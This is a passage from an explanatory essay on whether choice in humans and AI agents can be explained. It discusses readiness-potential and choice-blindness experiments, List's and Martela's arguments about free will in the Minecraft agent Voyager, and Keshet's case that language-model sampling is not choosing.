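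Schurger and colleagues ran Libet's task with 16 people. The researchers set the strength of the model's push, its leak and its threshold to match how long people waited before moving. With those values, the model also reproduced the shape of the readiness potential from three seconds to 0.15 seconds before the movement, accounting for 96% of its variation over time. This is a stricter test than fitting the model directly to the brain data.

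If the tally wanders all the time, it should sometimes be near the threshold even when the subject is not about to move, and an interruption at that moment should get a quick response. The researchers tested this prediction in a second version of the task, in which a click sometimes told the subject to press the button at once. Compared with the slowest third of responses, the quickest third followed a slow build-up that had begun well before the click. The subjects could not have been preparing for the click, since it came at unpredictable times, and the researchers excluded trials in which subjects said they had been about to move anyway.

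On this account, the brain commits to moving only when the tally crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement. Schurger's subjects reported their urge at almost exactly that time. If this account is right, the readiness potential does not show that the brain decides long before the person knows. But the model covers only the last second or two before an act, and Schurger and colleagues say their results offer a possible explanation of the readiness potential but do not prove it.

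Later work has not settled the question. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* argues that the evidence for a role of random fluctuations is still indirect. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) compared people skipping a tedious wait whenever they liked with people skipping it on instruction. Before self-chosen skips, the EEG became less variable from one trial to the next, which suggests that some consistent preparation also occurs. According to *Probing for intentions*, the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move. That could mean it is noise, but it could also mean that the preparation is unconscious.

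### Choices with something at stake

All these experiments used choices without consequences. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared such choices with ones that mattered to the same people. In each trial, 18 subjects saw the names of two non-profit organisations and pressed a key to choose the left or right one. In some blocks of trials, the choice determined which organisation would receive $1,000. In other blocks, each organisation received $500 whichever key the subject pressed. The screen and the movements were the same in both kinds of block. The subjects had rated the organisations beforehand, so the researchers knew which pairs would be hard to decide between.

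When the money depended on their choice, people took 2.3 seconds on average and followed their earlier ratings 91% of the time. When it did not, they took one second and followed their ratings 52% of the time, close to chance. Hard pairs slowed them down only when the choice mattered. They then took 2.5 seconds, compared with 2.1 for easy pairs, and followed their ratings 83% of the time, compared with 99%. The drift-diffusion model predicts this pattern when the difference in value between the options determines the drift.

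A clear readiness potential preceded the arbitrary choices but not the deliberate ones. In the last second before the press, the voltage sloped significantly downward in 14 of the 18 subjects in the arbitrary trials, but in only five in the deliberate trials. The researchers' first analysis was inconclusive on whether the readiness potential was absent from the deliberate trials or merely small. A second analysis, which measured the voltage relative to the half second just before the period of interest, gave moderate support for its absence. The difference between the two kinds of choice was much clearer, and it held up when the researchers compared subjects who were fast in deliberate trials with those who were slow in arbitrary ones.

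How people flick their wrists is therefore weak evidence about Maria's booking. Maoz and colleagues make the same point about moral responsibility, which concerns choices that people make for reasons. But the absence of one electrical signal does not show that conscious thought produced the donations, because deliberate choices may have unconscious precursors that an electrode at the top of the head does not detect.

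### Reasons people give afterwards

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested how reliably people can explain their own choices. Participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and said which face in each pair they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

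People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 70% were still undetected at the end of the experiment. When people missed a swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had in fact turned down. Some mentioned features that only this face had, which can't have been the reason for the original choice. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* notes that others have since found it in consumer preferences, moral decisions and people's reports of their own symptoms. It also concludes that impaired memory is not enough to produce the effect.

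*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers found no significant difference between explanations of swapped and genuine choices in certainty, detail, emotion or complexity. The made-up reasons may therefore be hard to recognise by how they sound.

However, people may notice more than they say. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence, partly from pupil size, that some people who say nothing about a swap have covertly detected it. If so, fewer people are blind to the swap than the original figures suggest, and politeness or doubt may account for some of the silence. This doesn't make people's explanations more reliable, because they still gave fluent reasons for a choice they had not made.

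The experiment leaves open the possibility that people are sometimes right about their reasons. Someone who was given the photograph she had chosen and said she liked the smile may well have chosen it for the smile. But her saying so is weak evidence, since she might have given an equally convincing reason for the other face.

### What is explained and what is not

Quick decisions between two given options are the best understood. If we know how strongly the evidence or the person's preferences favour one option and how cautious the person is, the drift-diffusion model gives the probability of each answer and the spread of response times. Researchers have also worked out an account of the last second or two before an arbitrary movement, though they still dispute how much of the build-up in brain activity is noise. They can use brain scans to predict an arbitrary choice several seconds ahead,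 slightly better than chance. These models and forecasts give the odds over many trials, but seldom predict with certainty what a person will do in a particular one.

None of this explains where options come from. The experimenters supplied the two buttons, the two organisations and the two faces. Maria had to think of the Italian and the Thai restaurant herself, out of the hundreds in her city, and she may have made most of the decision when only those two came to mind. The drift-diffusion model starts with the options already given, and has one bound for each.

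These experiments also do not show how people weigh reasons in a decision about a career or a marriage. Haynes told *Wired* that he could not reproduce a choice between two houses or two jobs well in a scanner (quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *The "free will" experiment*, 2010). Such choices are also hard to model. Someone who is offered a job abroad has to compare the salary with living far from an ailing parent. She may think about it for months, take advice and change her mind about what the question is. The model requires a single number for how strongly her reasons favour one side. It does not explain how she weighs the salary against the distance from her parent to reach that number, even though we can always say afterwards that the total evidence drifted towards staying.

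The least understood part of human choice is how people's values change. Maoz and colleagues took their subjects' ratings as given, as an experiment that lasts an afternoon almost has to. Some small changes have been documented. According to *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, people tend to like an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, and being handed an option they didn't choose can also shift their later preferences. These findings are far from explaining why someone who never wanted children comes to want them at thirty-five.

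## An agent playing Minecraft: choice as the best explanation of behaviour

The people in the laboratory chose between options an experimenter gave them. Minecraft is a video game in which players dig, build and fight in a landscape made of blocks, and they have to think of things to do themselves because the game has no set story or final goal. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) presented Voyager, a language-model agent that sets its own tasks in the game. The philosopher Frank Martela has since argued that Voyager has free will because we have to assume it does to understand its behaviour. He took this test from List, who ascribes free will to a system if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent that chooses.

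### How Voyager sets itself tasks

Voyager sends written requests to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. The version available at the time accepted only text, so Voyager's software describes the game in words: what the character is carrying, which blocks and creatures are nearby, the time of day, and the character's health, hunger and position. The request also lists the tasks that have succeeded and failed so far, and includes a first-person instruction, "My ultimate goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible", and a warning that the next task should not be too hard. GPT-4 then names a task, such as making a stone shovel.

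In response to a second request, GPT-4 writes a short program to carry out the task. The software runs the program in the game and reports what happened. If the character does not have enough wood for the handle, the software might report that the character needs two more planks, and GPT-4 revises the program. One program tried to make an acacia axe, which does not exist in Minecraft. After the error message, GPT-4 rewrote the program to make a wooden axe.

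The software then prompts GPT-4 again to judge whether the task is complete and, if not, to explain what went wrong. If GPT-4 judges the task complete, the software stores the program in a library and requests a new task. After four failed attempts, it moves on to a different task. For each later task, it retrieves the five stored programs whose descriptions fit best, so that GPT-4 can build on them.

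In the 2023 tests, Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents that Wang and colleagues compared it with. It made its first wooden tool after 6 rounds on average, its first stone tool after 11 and its first iron tool after 21. It made a diamond tool in only one of three runs, after 102 rounds. AutoGPT, an agent program popular at the time, needed 92 rounds for a wooden tool and never made a diamond one. The comparison may favour Voyager, because the other agents were developed for text tasks and the researchers had to adapt them to the game.

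They also tested how much depends on which task comes next. When they replaced GPT-4's tasks with random ones, Voyager found 93% fewer items, since some tasks are too hard until others are done. A list of tasks written by people, which ignored the character's current situation, also did worse than GPT-4's.

### Three conditions for free will

List starts from the way courts treat people. A judge looks at ordinary capacities to distinguish a planned crime from the harm a sleepwalker causes, and does not ask whether the criminal could have broken the laws of nature or controlled everything that shaped his character. List identifies three such capacities. Intentional agency is the capacity to act towards goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. Alternative possibilities are different courses of action that the agent could take. Causal control means that the agent's beliefs, desires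 and intentions make the difference to what it does. List holds that a system has free will if and only if it has all three.

To find out whether a system has these capacities, List asks what best explains its behaviour. In the first version of his paper, from late 2024, he asked whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view the system as an agent that chooses. By March 2025, he asked only for "good explanatory reasons" to do so. This standard is weaker, but he still requires an explanation based on choice to be clearly better than the alternatives, which is why he denies that chess computers have free will.

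He defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved or a ranking of such states. These definitions concern what a state does in the system, whatever it is made of. Something in Voyager counts as the belief that the character has no planks if it represents this and leads Voyager to fetch some. The believer would be Voyager as a whole, including its requests, library and connection to the game. List thinks free will also belongs to the whole system and not to the computer that runs it, much as it belongs to a person and not to her brain.

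Some candidates for beliefs and desires in Voyager are easy to find, because the character's possessions and the ultimate goal are written in the request. But a sheet of paper doesn't believe the sentences written on it, so the model must also use these sentences in the right way. Philosophers disagree about whether language models do. Critics point out that a model may give inconsistent answers to different users, and suspect that it only produces text that fits statistically with what came before. Levinstein and Herrmann, whom List quotes, reply that a system that learns to predict text might well develop beliefs, since an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. They consider this largely an empirical question. List also cites experiments by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that track places and dates.

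Voyager's behaviour provides some evidence of choice. After the game reported missing planks, the revised program fetched some. Some of Voyager's mistakes are also easy to describe as false beliefs. GPT-4 occasionally set the task of making a copper sword, which does not exist in the game, and it tended to use cobblestone as fuel, although cobblestone does not burn in Minecraft.

### Does choice need alternatives?

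Not everyone accepts that free will requires alternative possibilities. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for something he could not have avoided. In his best-known example, a man wants someone to do something and is ready to interfere with that person's brain if he seems about to decide against it. The person decides to do it for his own reasons, so the man never interferes. The person could not have done otherwise, but he acted exactly as he would have if the man had not been there, and it seems right to hold him responsible.

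We can build the same case around Voyager. Suppose a researcher wants it to mine iron next and will overwrite any other task GPT-4 proposes before the program runs. GPT-4 proposes mining iron, so the researcher does nothing. If Voyager ever chooses its tasks, it seems to have chosen this one, although no other task could have gone ahead.

Dennett's example of Martin Luther supports the same conclusion without anyone standing by to intervene. Dennett thinks Luther's refusal to recant was free because Luther was its author. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2014) replied that Luther could have recanted by going against his values. List allowed that fully endorsing one's action may be necessary for free will, but he did not think it was sufficient, and he considered a notion of free will that never includes the ability to do otherwise "watered-down".

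This reply works better for Luther than for Frankfurt's example, in which the person could not have acted otherwise even by betraying his values. One could answer that an alternative remains, since GPT-4 could have named another task even if the researcher had then overwritten it. Or one could say that free will is a general capacity, which someone may have without having alternatives on every occasion. In the March 2025 version, List required only that an agent "sometimes" has alternatives, which would allow for Frankfurt's case. His definition in the August version omits "sometimes".

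### Options in a deterministic system

List rejects the common compatibilist reading that someone can do otherwise if she would succeed by trying. A person with a deep obsession may be unable even to try, and we would not say that she can do otherwise, even if she would succeed if she tried. Other compatibilists say that someone can do otherwise if she has a general disposition to succeed when she tries. But a pianist may be disposed to play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly and still freeze at an audition, where that disposition is of little help. List therefore requires that the agent have more than one possible course of action in her actual situation.

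This seems to rule out free will in a deterministic world, where only one thing can happen next. List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. A system with four states illustrates this.

Suppose a computer runs a game character and has four possible micro-states, numbered 1 to 4. By a fixed rule, state 1 leads to state 3, state 2 leads to state 4, and the computer stays in state 3 or 4 once it gets there. States 1 and 2 differ in some detail of the electronics, but the character's goals, beliefs and surroundings are the same in both, so an observer who describes the system in terms of the character calls both "at the fork". The observer calls state 3 "mining" and state 4 "hunting".

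| Micro-state now | Micro-state next | Character now | Character next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | at the fork | mining |
| 2 | 4 | at the fork | hunting |
| 3 | 3 | mining | mining |
| 4 | 4 | hunting | hunting |

Each number has exactly one successor, so at the level of the electronics nothing is ever open. To find out what the character can do next, we apply the rule to every micro-state that fits its present description:

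Next("at the fork") = {mining, hunting}, because 1 → 3 and 2 → 4

The character's history branches although the computer's does not. This requires multiple realizability, which means that the same state of the character can correspond to more than one micro-state of the computer. It is compatible with supervenience, which means that the character's state cannot differ unless the micro-state differs too. Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, criticizes List's account of free will but accepts this part of it.

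List calls an action agentially possible if the state of the agent and its surroundings, described in this coarser way, leaves it open. He argues that this is the notion that matters when we ask what someone could have done, because we need it to explain actions. Political scientists explain a vote by supposing that the voter could vote for any of several parties, evaluated them in light of her goals and picked one on that basis. We also usually want to know why someone did one thing rather than another, and such an explanation presupposes that they could have done something else. Physics gives us no explanation of this kind, so List considers physical possibility the wrong notion here.

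Branching is easy to find. If we describe a die only as having just been thrown, six results are possible, even if its exact speed and spin determine the result. Nobody thinks the die has options, because regarding it as an agent explains nothing about it. For List, then, branching provides alternatives to choose from only where ascribing beliefs and goals to a system already helps explain its behaviour, so we cannot check the condition of alternative possibilities on its own.

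Whether Voyager has alternatives also depends on how finely we describe it. Wang and colleagues allowed GPT-4 a little randomness when it proposed tasks, to encourage variety, but none when it wrote programs. Without randomness, the exact wording of the request should determine the program. An explanation in terms of goals and beliefs leaves out much of this wording, such as the order in which the request lists the character's possessions. Two requests may therefore describe the same goal and beliefs but lead to different programs. This means Voyager has alternatives if we describe it by its goals and beliefs, but not if we describe it by the exact text. List prefers the coarser description because it explains the behaviour better.

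### What the goal changes

A system might have a goal and several options without the goal having any influence on what it does. To exclude such cases, List requires two statements to be true of the mental state that supposedly causes an action:

1. If the agent had not been in that state, it would not have performed the action.
2. If the agent had been in that state in other, similar circumstances, it would also have performed the action.

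List gives the example of raising his arm to vote yes in a committee. He would have kept his arm down if he had not intended to vote yes. Given that intention, he would still have raised it in slightly different circumstances, such as sitting in another chair.

The exact state of his brain does not meet both requirements. Many slightly different brain states would have amounted to the same intention. If he had not been in that exact state, he would probably have been in one of the others and still raised his arm. The first statement is therefore false of the brain state but true of the intention. List can use this to answer anyone who says that the neurons, or the logic gates, are the only cause. List agrees that physical states carry out the intention, but a colleague who wants to change the man's vote has to change his mind, and is more likely to do so by arguing with him than by altering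 his neurons.

Some of the Voyager experiments bear on these two statements. Wang and colleagues emptied the character's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four tasks it had not done before, including making a compass and filling a bucket with lava. Voyager completed each task in all three attempts. The task clearly made a difference to what Voyager did, and Voyager reliably achieved the same result when a task was repeated. Its control has limits, though, as the single diamond tool shows.

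But people set the tasks in this experiment. It shows that a task controls what Voyager does, whoever set it. To test whether the ultimate goal controls which tasks GPT-4 names, we would have to change the goal and see whether the tasks changed to match. The researchers removed or replaced six components of Voyager to see what each contributed, but the goal was not one of them. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), a later project that builds on Voyager, the request for new tasks focuses on collecting resources, from wood up to diamond. If so, that may explain Voyager's progress through the tools better than any general aim to discover diverse things.

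Even a thermostat satisfies both statements, since the heating comes on at a different temperature if we change the target. Causal control therefore excludes systems whose goals have no effect, but it does little to separate people from simple devices. To separate them, List relies on whether explaining behaviour in terms of agency is clearly better than the alternatives.

### Martela's argument

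Martela told ZME Science (*Does AI have free will?*) that he was following the news about language models when it occurred to him that they met the three conditions. In his 2025 paper in *AI and Ethics*, he examined Voyager and Spitenik, an imagined killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's uncrewed aircraft. He concluded that both seem to meet all three conditions (Aalto University, *AI meets the conditions for having free will*). He thinks the result applies broadly to current agents that use language models.

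Martela argues that these systems have what he calls functional free will. In his view, we can never observe a choice from the inside, so if we can make sense of the behaviour of a person, an animal or a machine only by assuming that it chooses freely, we should conclude that it does. List considers this broadly consistent with his own approach but would drop the word "functional", because it might suggest that a physical and more genuine kind of free will also exists. List is also more cautious about present systems. He aims to say what free will in a machine would require and does not claim that any current system has it.

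The drone adds little to the argument because Martela stipulates its abilities. It can show that a machine with those abilities would meet the conditions, but not that anyone has built one. Voyager is a real system, so the question is whether we need to regard it as choosing in order to understand it.

People find such explanations useful. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the conduct of real AI agents and explained it by their apparent motives. But people also explain a chess computer's moves by what it wants, and List does not take this as proof that the computer chooses. Martela therefore has to show that explanations without choice are clearly worse in Voyager's case.

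One such explanation is that GPT-4 repeats what people have written about Minecraft. It learned from internet text, and players' guides recommend making wooden tools first, then stone, then iron. Perhaps GPT-4 reads the list of completed tasks and names whatever a guide would put next. This explains the order of the tools without attributing any aim to Voyager. It might also explain the copper sword. The game has copper and swords made of other metals, so "copper sword" looks like a phrase a guide could contain.

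Voyager's responses to its situation are harder to explain in this way. Voyager did worse with a fixed list of tasks than with GPT-4's suggestions, so it seems to matter that GPT-4 takes the character's circumstances into account. In the published examples, GPT-4 also corrects the particular mistake that the game has reported. One could reply that it learned from the internet how players deal with missing planks, too. But the more of these responses the explanation has to cover, the closer it comes to the claim that GPT-4 does what someone with this goal and this information would do, which already explains the behaviour by goals and beliefs.

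Researchers could help decide between the two explanations by changing the game's recipes so that the advice on the internet is wrong. If Voyager kept trying the usual sequence despite repeated failures, imitation would be the better explanation. If its tasks soon fitted the new recipes, this would support the view that it uses information about the game to pursue a goal.

### When people start and supervise the action

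Nyholm, whom List quotes, sees the work of such machines as a collaboration that people start, supervise and manage. Voyager's creators did these things to different degrees. They started each run and wrote the ultimate goal. During a run, nobody approved the tasks or corrected the programs. But the researchers had managed a good deal in advance by deciding which commands a program could use, how many attempts it got and what advice GPT-4 received about suitable tasks.

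People were much more involved when Voyager built a house. GPT-4 could not see the result, so they either told it what looked wrong or divided the job into steps and assigned these one by one. Nyholm's description fits this case very well, but it fits the ordinary runs less well because GPT-4 filled both roles in them.

List replies that agency can lie dormant until someone activates it. He also points out that the capacity to take initiative comes in degrees, and is greater the more complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are. By this standard, Voyager takes more initiative than a chatbot that answers a single question, but much less than a human player, who can also tire of Minecraft and decide to stop playing.

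List also compares AI systems to corporations, which depend on people for everything they do. The philosopher Kendy Hess argues that corporations act for reasons of their own and are not just puppets of outside forces, and List agrees that they can have free will. The comparison will not persuade anyone who regards talk of a corporation's choices as shorthand for its managers' choices. But for those who accept it, human involvement at every step is no reason to deny that a system is an agent.

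### Autonomy, free will and responsibility

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* argues that List confuses free will with functional autonomy. A system has functional autonomy if it pursues fixed ends flexibly without human intervention. Strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals on the basis of values. Moral responsibility further requires sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on reasons. On this view, Voyager has only functional autonomy. It can drop the task of making a shovel, but it cannot decide that its goal of discovering diverse things is pointless.

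The two philosophers fear that developers will use List's account to evade responsibility by saying that the system made the decision. List's account does not excuse them, because on his view free will alone does not make a system responsible. Martela goes further and thinks we may blame an AI system for what it does, but he leaves the main responsibility with the developer. In a comparison reported by ZME Science, he says that when a dog attacks a child, we blame the dog and try to train it, but its owner is still responsible. Companies may misuse the claim that their product has free will, but this does not show that the claim is false.

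The demand for revisable goals is a more serious challenge. Many people would say that Voyager lacks something important because it has to keep the goal it was given. The Tehran paper draws on the philosopher Robert Kane, who requires free agents to be the ultimate source of their own ends. List considers it unrealistic to demand control over everything that shaped one's preferences, since no human has it. Revising a goal on the basis of one's values requires less. Still, we would need to know whether people really revise their ultimate goals or only find new ways of serving them, and little is known about how human values change. The paper also holds that goal revision requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt, but that is a separate claim that needs its own argument.

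The paper also objects that List treats high-level descriptions as convenient summaries of what really goes on, with no causal role. This is mistaken, because his condition of causal control requires an agent's goals and beliefs to make the difference to what it does.

Wright separates choice from responsibility without relying on consciousness. If our best theories of human behaviour need the idea that people have alternatives, we may have reason to believe in alternatives of the kind these theories use, but it does not follow that such alternatives are enough to justify blame. Explaining a practice differs from justifying it. An anthropologist can explain an ancient ritual by what people believed about their gods without justifying the ritual.

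List replied, in correspondence with Wright, that responsibility belongs to the level of agency and that particle physics has no bearing on it. Wright agrees that we discuss responsibility at this level, but he thinks our ordinary idea of it may include a condition that nobody could meet in a deterministic world, and that List's argument does not rule this out. If he is right, List may have described a real kind of choice that does not settle the traditional dispute about free will.

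### Would better knowledge abolish the choice?

List would ascribe choice to an AI system too complex to explain in any other way, but which explanations are feasible depends on how much we know. Suppose researchers discover a simple rule that predicts every task GPT-4 will propose. Nobody would then need to ascribe goals to Voyager, so by List's test it would no longer count as choosing, even though nothing about it had changed. It would be absurd to say that Voyager made choices until the researchers published their rule. It would be just as odd to say that it made choices when its users explained its behaviour but not when its engineers did.

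Wright raises a similar problem about alternative possibilities. He imagines a deterministic machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom passes through, and a green light comes on if it hits the surface around the slit. Scientists who see only the lights will say that either could come on. They then install a detector that measures each atom's velocity after its release. If the reading shows that this atom will pass through the slit, it is hard to insist that the green light could still come on. They may say that it sometimes does, but in this case calling it "possible" seems to have meant only that they did not yet know which light would come on.

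Wright applies this to people with the example of a Londoner who wonders on Friday whether to visit a friend in Manchester and then stays at home. If determinism is true, the atoms that make up her body could not have been in Manchester on Saturday. Her body therefore could not have been there either, and since she cannot go anywhere without it, she could not have gone. List would object to the step from the atoms to the body, because it moves from what is physically possible to what is possible for an agent. Wright devised the case of the atoms and the lights to support this step.

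Other critics also attack the connection between the two levels. In *On the foundations of the problem of free will*, Galeazzi and Rendsvig argue that List's model is formally consistent but fails to establish a satisfactory compatibilism because of a controversial assumption about knowledge. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) uses a probabilistic model to argue that, under assumptions List is committed to, physical determinism makes it impossible for an agent to do otherwise.

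Suppose that, in the system with four states, the computer is in state 1 two-thirds of the time when the character is at the fork, and in state 2 the rest of the time. The probability that the character will mine is 2/3 given only that it is at the fork, and 1 given that the computer is also in state 1. Both figures are correct. An incompatibilist will say that in state 1 the character could not have gone hunting, and that the 2/3 reflects our ignorance of the computer's state. List will say that what the character could have done depends on its state as an agent, which is the same whether the computer is in state 1 or state 2.

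List has a further reply to the charge that choice depends on our ignorance. Dennett sometimes defines intentional systems by how usefully we can predict them, but List thinks a successful explanation is only evidence that a system is an agent and does not make it one. He compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. Similarly, we believe in gravity because it explains so much, but gravity does not depend on our explanations. If researchers found a simple rule behind Voyager's tasks, List could say that Voyager had never made choices and that we had been mistaken.

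List also does not think that more detailed knowledge of a mechanism always provides a better explanation. *Agential possibilities* (List, 2023) discusses Laplace's demon, an imaginary observer who knows the complete state of a deterministic universe and can calculate everything that will ever happen. The demon could predict that an arm will go up in a committee meeting without mentioning anyone's intentions. But to explain what would have kept the arm down, it would have to examine many other arrangements of particles and sort those that lead to a raised arm from those that do not. On List's view of causes, it would find that the voter intends to vote yes in the first group and not in the second, so even the demon would have a use for the notion of an intention.

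Understanding a system better may even give us more reason to ascribe choice to it. List points out that people want AI systems whose decisions they can understand, and that this gives engineers a reason to build systems with stable states that work like beliefs and goals. We would regard such a system as choosing because we understood it well.

Whether new knowledge changes the verdict therefore depends on what we learn. A complete record of GPT-4's arithmetic would not change List's verdict, because nobody could tell from it why Voyager made a shovel. Discovering that GPT-4 works through a fixed list whatever its goal would rightly change it, because the goal would then make no difference. It would be like discovering that a chess program looks up its moves in a table when we thought it was comparing them. List concedes that new scientific findings could likewise force us to give up his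 account of human free will, though they would also undermine our practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and intentions.

List's verdict on the chess computer does not fit well with these replies. The small program that compares White's three moves represents its options, and its scoring rule makes the difference to which one it plays. List nevertheless denies that the program chooses, because we can explain its behaviour just as well without mentioning choice. If explanations are only evidence, a simple description of the program should not count against what we can see in its code.

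List could say that the program's representations are too primitive to count as beliefs, since he allows that agency can be richer or poorer. But then the program would fail to qualify because its representations are poor, not because it is easy to explain. By the same reasoning, the fact that GPT-4 is too complicated for anyone to explain in detail would not be enough for Voyager to qualify. Storms are also too complicated to explain molecule by molecule, and they do not choose. To support Martela's claim, we would need evidence that GPT-4 has internal states that represent the game and the goal, and that these states make the difference to which task it names.

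## A language model picking its next word: sampling, planning and choosing

GPT-4 named Voyager's next task the way it writes any text, one word at a time, drawing each word at random from the likely ones. People who deny that language models choose often point to this random draw. Whether they are right depends on how the draw works and what the model computes before it.

### From scores to a word

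Suppose the booking program has written "I will reserve a table at the", and only "Italian" or "Thai" can follow. The language model gives each word a score, say 2.0 for "Italian" and 1.6 for "Thai". A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(word) = exp(z / T) / (sum of exp(z / T) over all words)

Here z is the word's score and T is the temperature, a number that engineers set. The exponential function makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. At temperature 1, the two terms are exp(2.0) = 7.39 and exp(1.6) = 4.95, so "Italian" has a probability of 7.39/12.34, or about 60%. The software then generates a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "Italian" if the number is below 0.6.

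With two words the formula becomes simpler:

P("Italian") = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂) / T))

Only the difference between the scores matters, and here it is 0.4. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 in effect doubles this difference, which raises "Italian" to 69%. At temperature 2 it falls to 55%. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead always takes the word with the higher score. Real models score many thousands of words, and engineers often restrict the draw to the most probable ones so that the text doesn't occasionally turn into nonsense.

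The drift-diffusion model gives the same curve for a person judging which of two patches is brighter, including the 60% and 69% in the earlier example. The curve therefore can't determine whether either of them chooses. If it proved that the program only computes, it would prove the same of the person. Matching the person's curve doesn't prove that the program chooses either, since a weighted coin can also land on heads 60% of the time.

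People take longer to choose when the patches are nearly equal, whereas a standard language model does roughly the same amount of work for every word, however close the scores are. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes an argument by Kambhampati and others that a system which takes constant time over each word cannot be reasoning in a principled way. This may be true of a single word, but a model that writes out intermediate steps can take longer over a harder problem by writing more words.

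### Keshet's argument from commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not morally responsible for what they write. He starts from the premise that responsibility requires commitment. Someone who deliberately deceives another person has committed himself to a course of action, and we can ask him to justify it, whereas we don't usually blame someone for harm he causes during an epileptic seizure, because he hasn't committed himself to anything.

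Keshet adds that an agent can make a commitment only if its mental states mean something to the agent itself and it can take an action as its own. A person who makes a promise understands what she has committed to. She can later see whether she has kept the promise, and can admit a failure or disown it. Keshet thinks responsibility requires no free will beyond this kind of agency, so he does not require an undetermined future. He argues that language models have no meaning of their own and cannot take an action as their own. They therefore lack free will, and responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them.

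This conclusion is about responsibility, and a being might choose without being responsible, as List thinks great apes do. But Keshet also writes that the random draw is not a process in which the system deliberates, evaluates alternatives or commits to an outcome, and this claim bears directly on choice.

He is surely right about the draw itself. Randomness makes an output harder to predict but does not make anyone its author, which is the problem of luck again. But a model still writes at temperature 0, where there is no draw. If language models do not choose, the reason must be how they score possible next words.

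### Borrowed meaning and meaning of one's own

Keshet uses a thermometer to explain the difference between borrowed meaning and meaning of one's own. Its display reads "22°C", but only people take this to be about the temperature. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but not mistaken. Someone who thinks she sees a dog in the yard when there is none is mistaken, because her thought is about a dog whether or not anyone interprets it. Philosophers call the thermometer's kind of meaning derived intentionality and the person's kind intrinsic intentionality.

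Keshet relies on two older arguments to show that language models have only the derived kind. John Searle argued in 1980 that following rules for handling symbols is not enough for understanding them. He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to hand out in response to those that come in. People outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that symbols defined only by other symbols never acquire a meaning of their own. Relying on such definitions would be like trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

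Searle's argument applies to every program. If it succeeds, no experiment on a language model could matter, since any mechanism researchers found would only be more rule-following. The usual reply is that the man in the room is only part of a larger system, which might understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese. Intuitions about this case differ, and neither side has found a way to settle it.

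Evidence matters more to Harnad's argument, because a system could in principle connect its symbols to things. GPT-4 revised Voyager's programs when the game reported missing planks, so its word "planks" has some connection to the planks in the game, although the report also arrives as text. Keshet considers models that also process images and sound, and cites studies in which they made little use of the image and relied on what usually goes with the text. These findings are evidence that the models' connection to the world is weak, but they give no reason to think that a better model could not have a stronger one.

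Keshet also argues that because training rewards language models for accurate statistics about words, regardless of meaning or truth, the resulting skill is pattern recognition. But knowing what a system is trained to do does not tell us how it does it. Leela's network produces one move at a time, yet Jenner and colleagues found that it represents later moves. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) makes the same point about language models, which develop strategies during training that their developers cannot easily identify.

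### Reasoning models and four objections

Some language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Engineers can also have a model produce several solutions and keep the most frequent answer, or explore a tree of partial solutions and continue with those that score best. Such a program produces alternatives and selects among them, but Keshet argues that it selects by probability, consistency or an external score, and never recognises one alternative as better supported by reasons. He regards the intermediate steps as more text from the same statistical process.

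This reply makes his standard stricter. Besides evaluating alternatives, the system must now understand them as competing reasons and endorse one as its own conclusion. McCarthy's chess program would fail this test, and so might a person who takes the nearer of two free seats without thinking. The standard may be sensible for responsibility, but it needs a separate argument as a condition for choice in general.

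In an appendix, Keshet answers four objections, including one from Dennett's intentional stance, on which we would credit a language model with beliefs because doing so helps us predict it. Keshet replies that predicting the model successfully does not make its states mean anything to it. The two tic-tac-toe programs partly support him, because an opponent can predict both equally well even though only one compares moves.

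Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, so a machine with the right organisation would have beliefs. Keshet says that matching inputs and outputs does not establish that the system's states mean anything to it. That is true, but functionalists also care about what happens between input and output, so the internal causes of a model's output are relevant to their case. In July 2026 Anthropic reported on a set of internal patterns in Claude that the model can use flexibly. Once the pattern for "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Nothing inside a thermometer uses the reading in this way. But the same work found that these patterns play no part in most of what the model does, including fluent speech and the recall of simple facts. Keshet could still say that a state with many uses may mean nothing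 to the system that has it.

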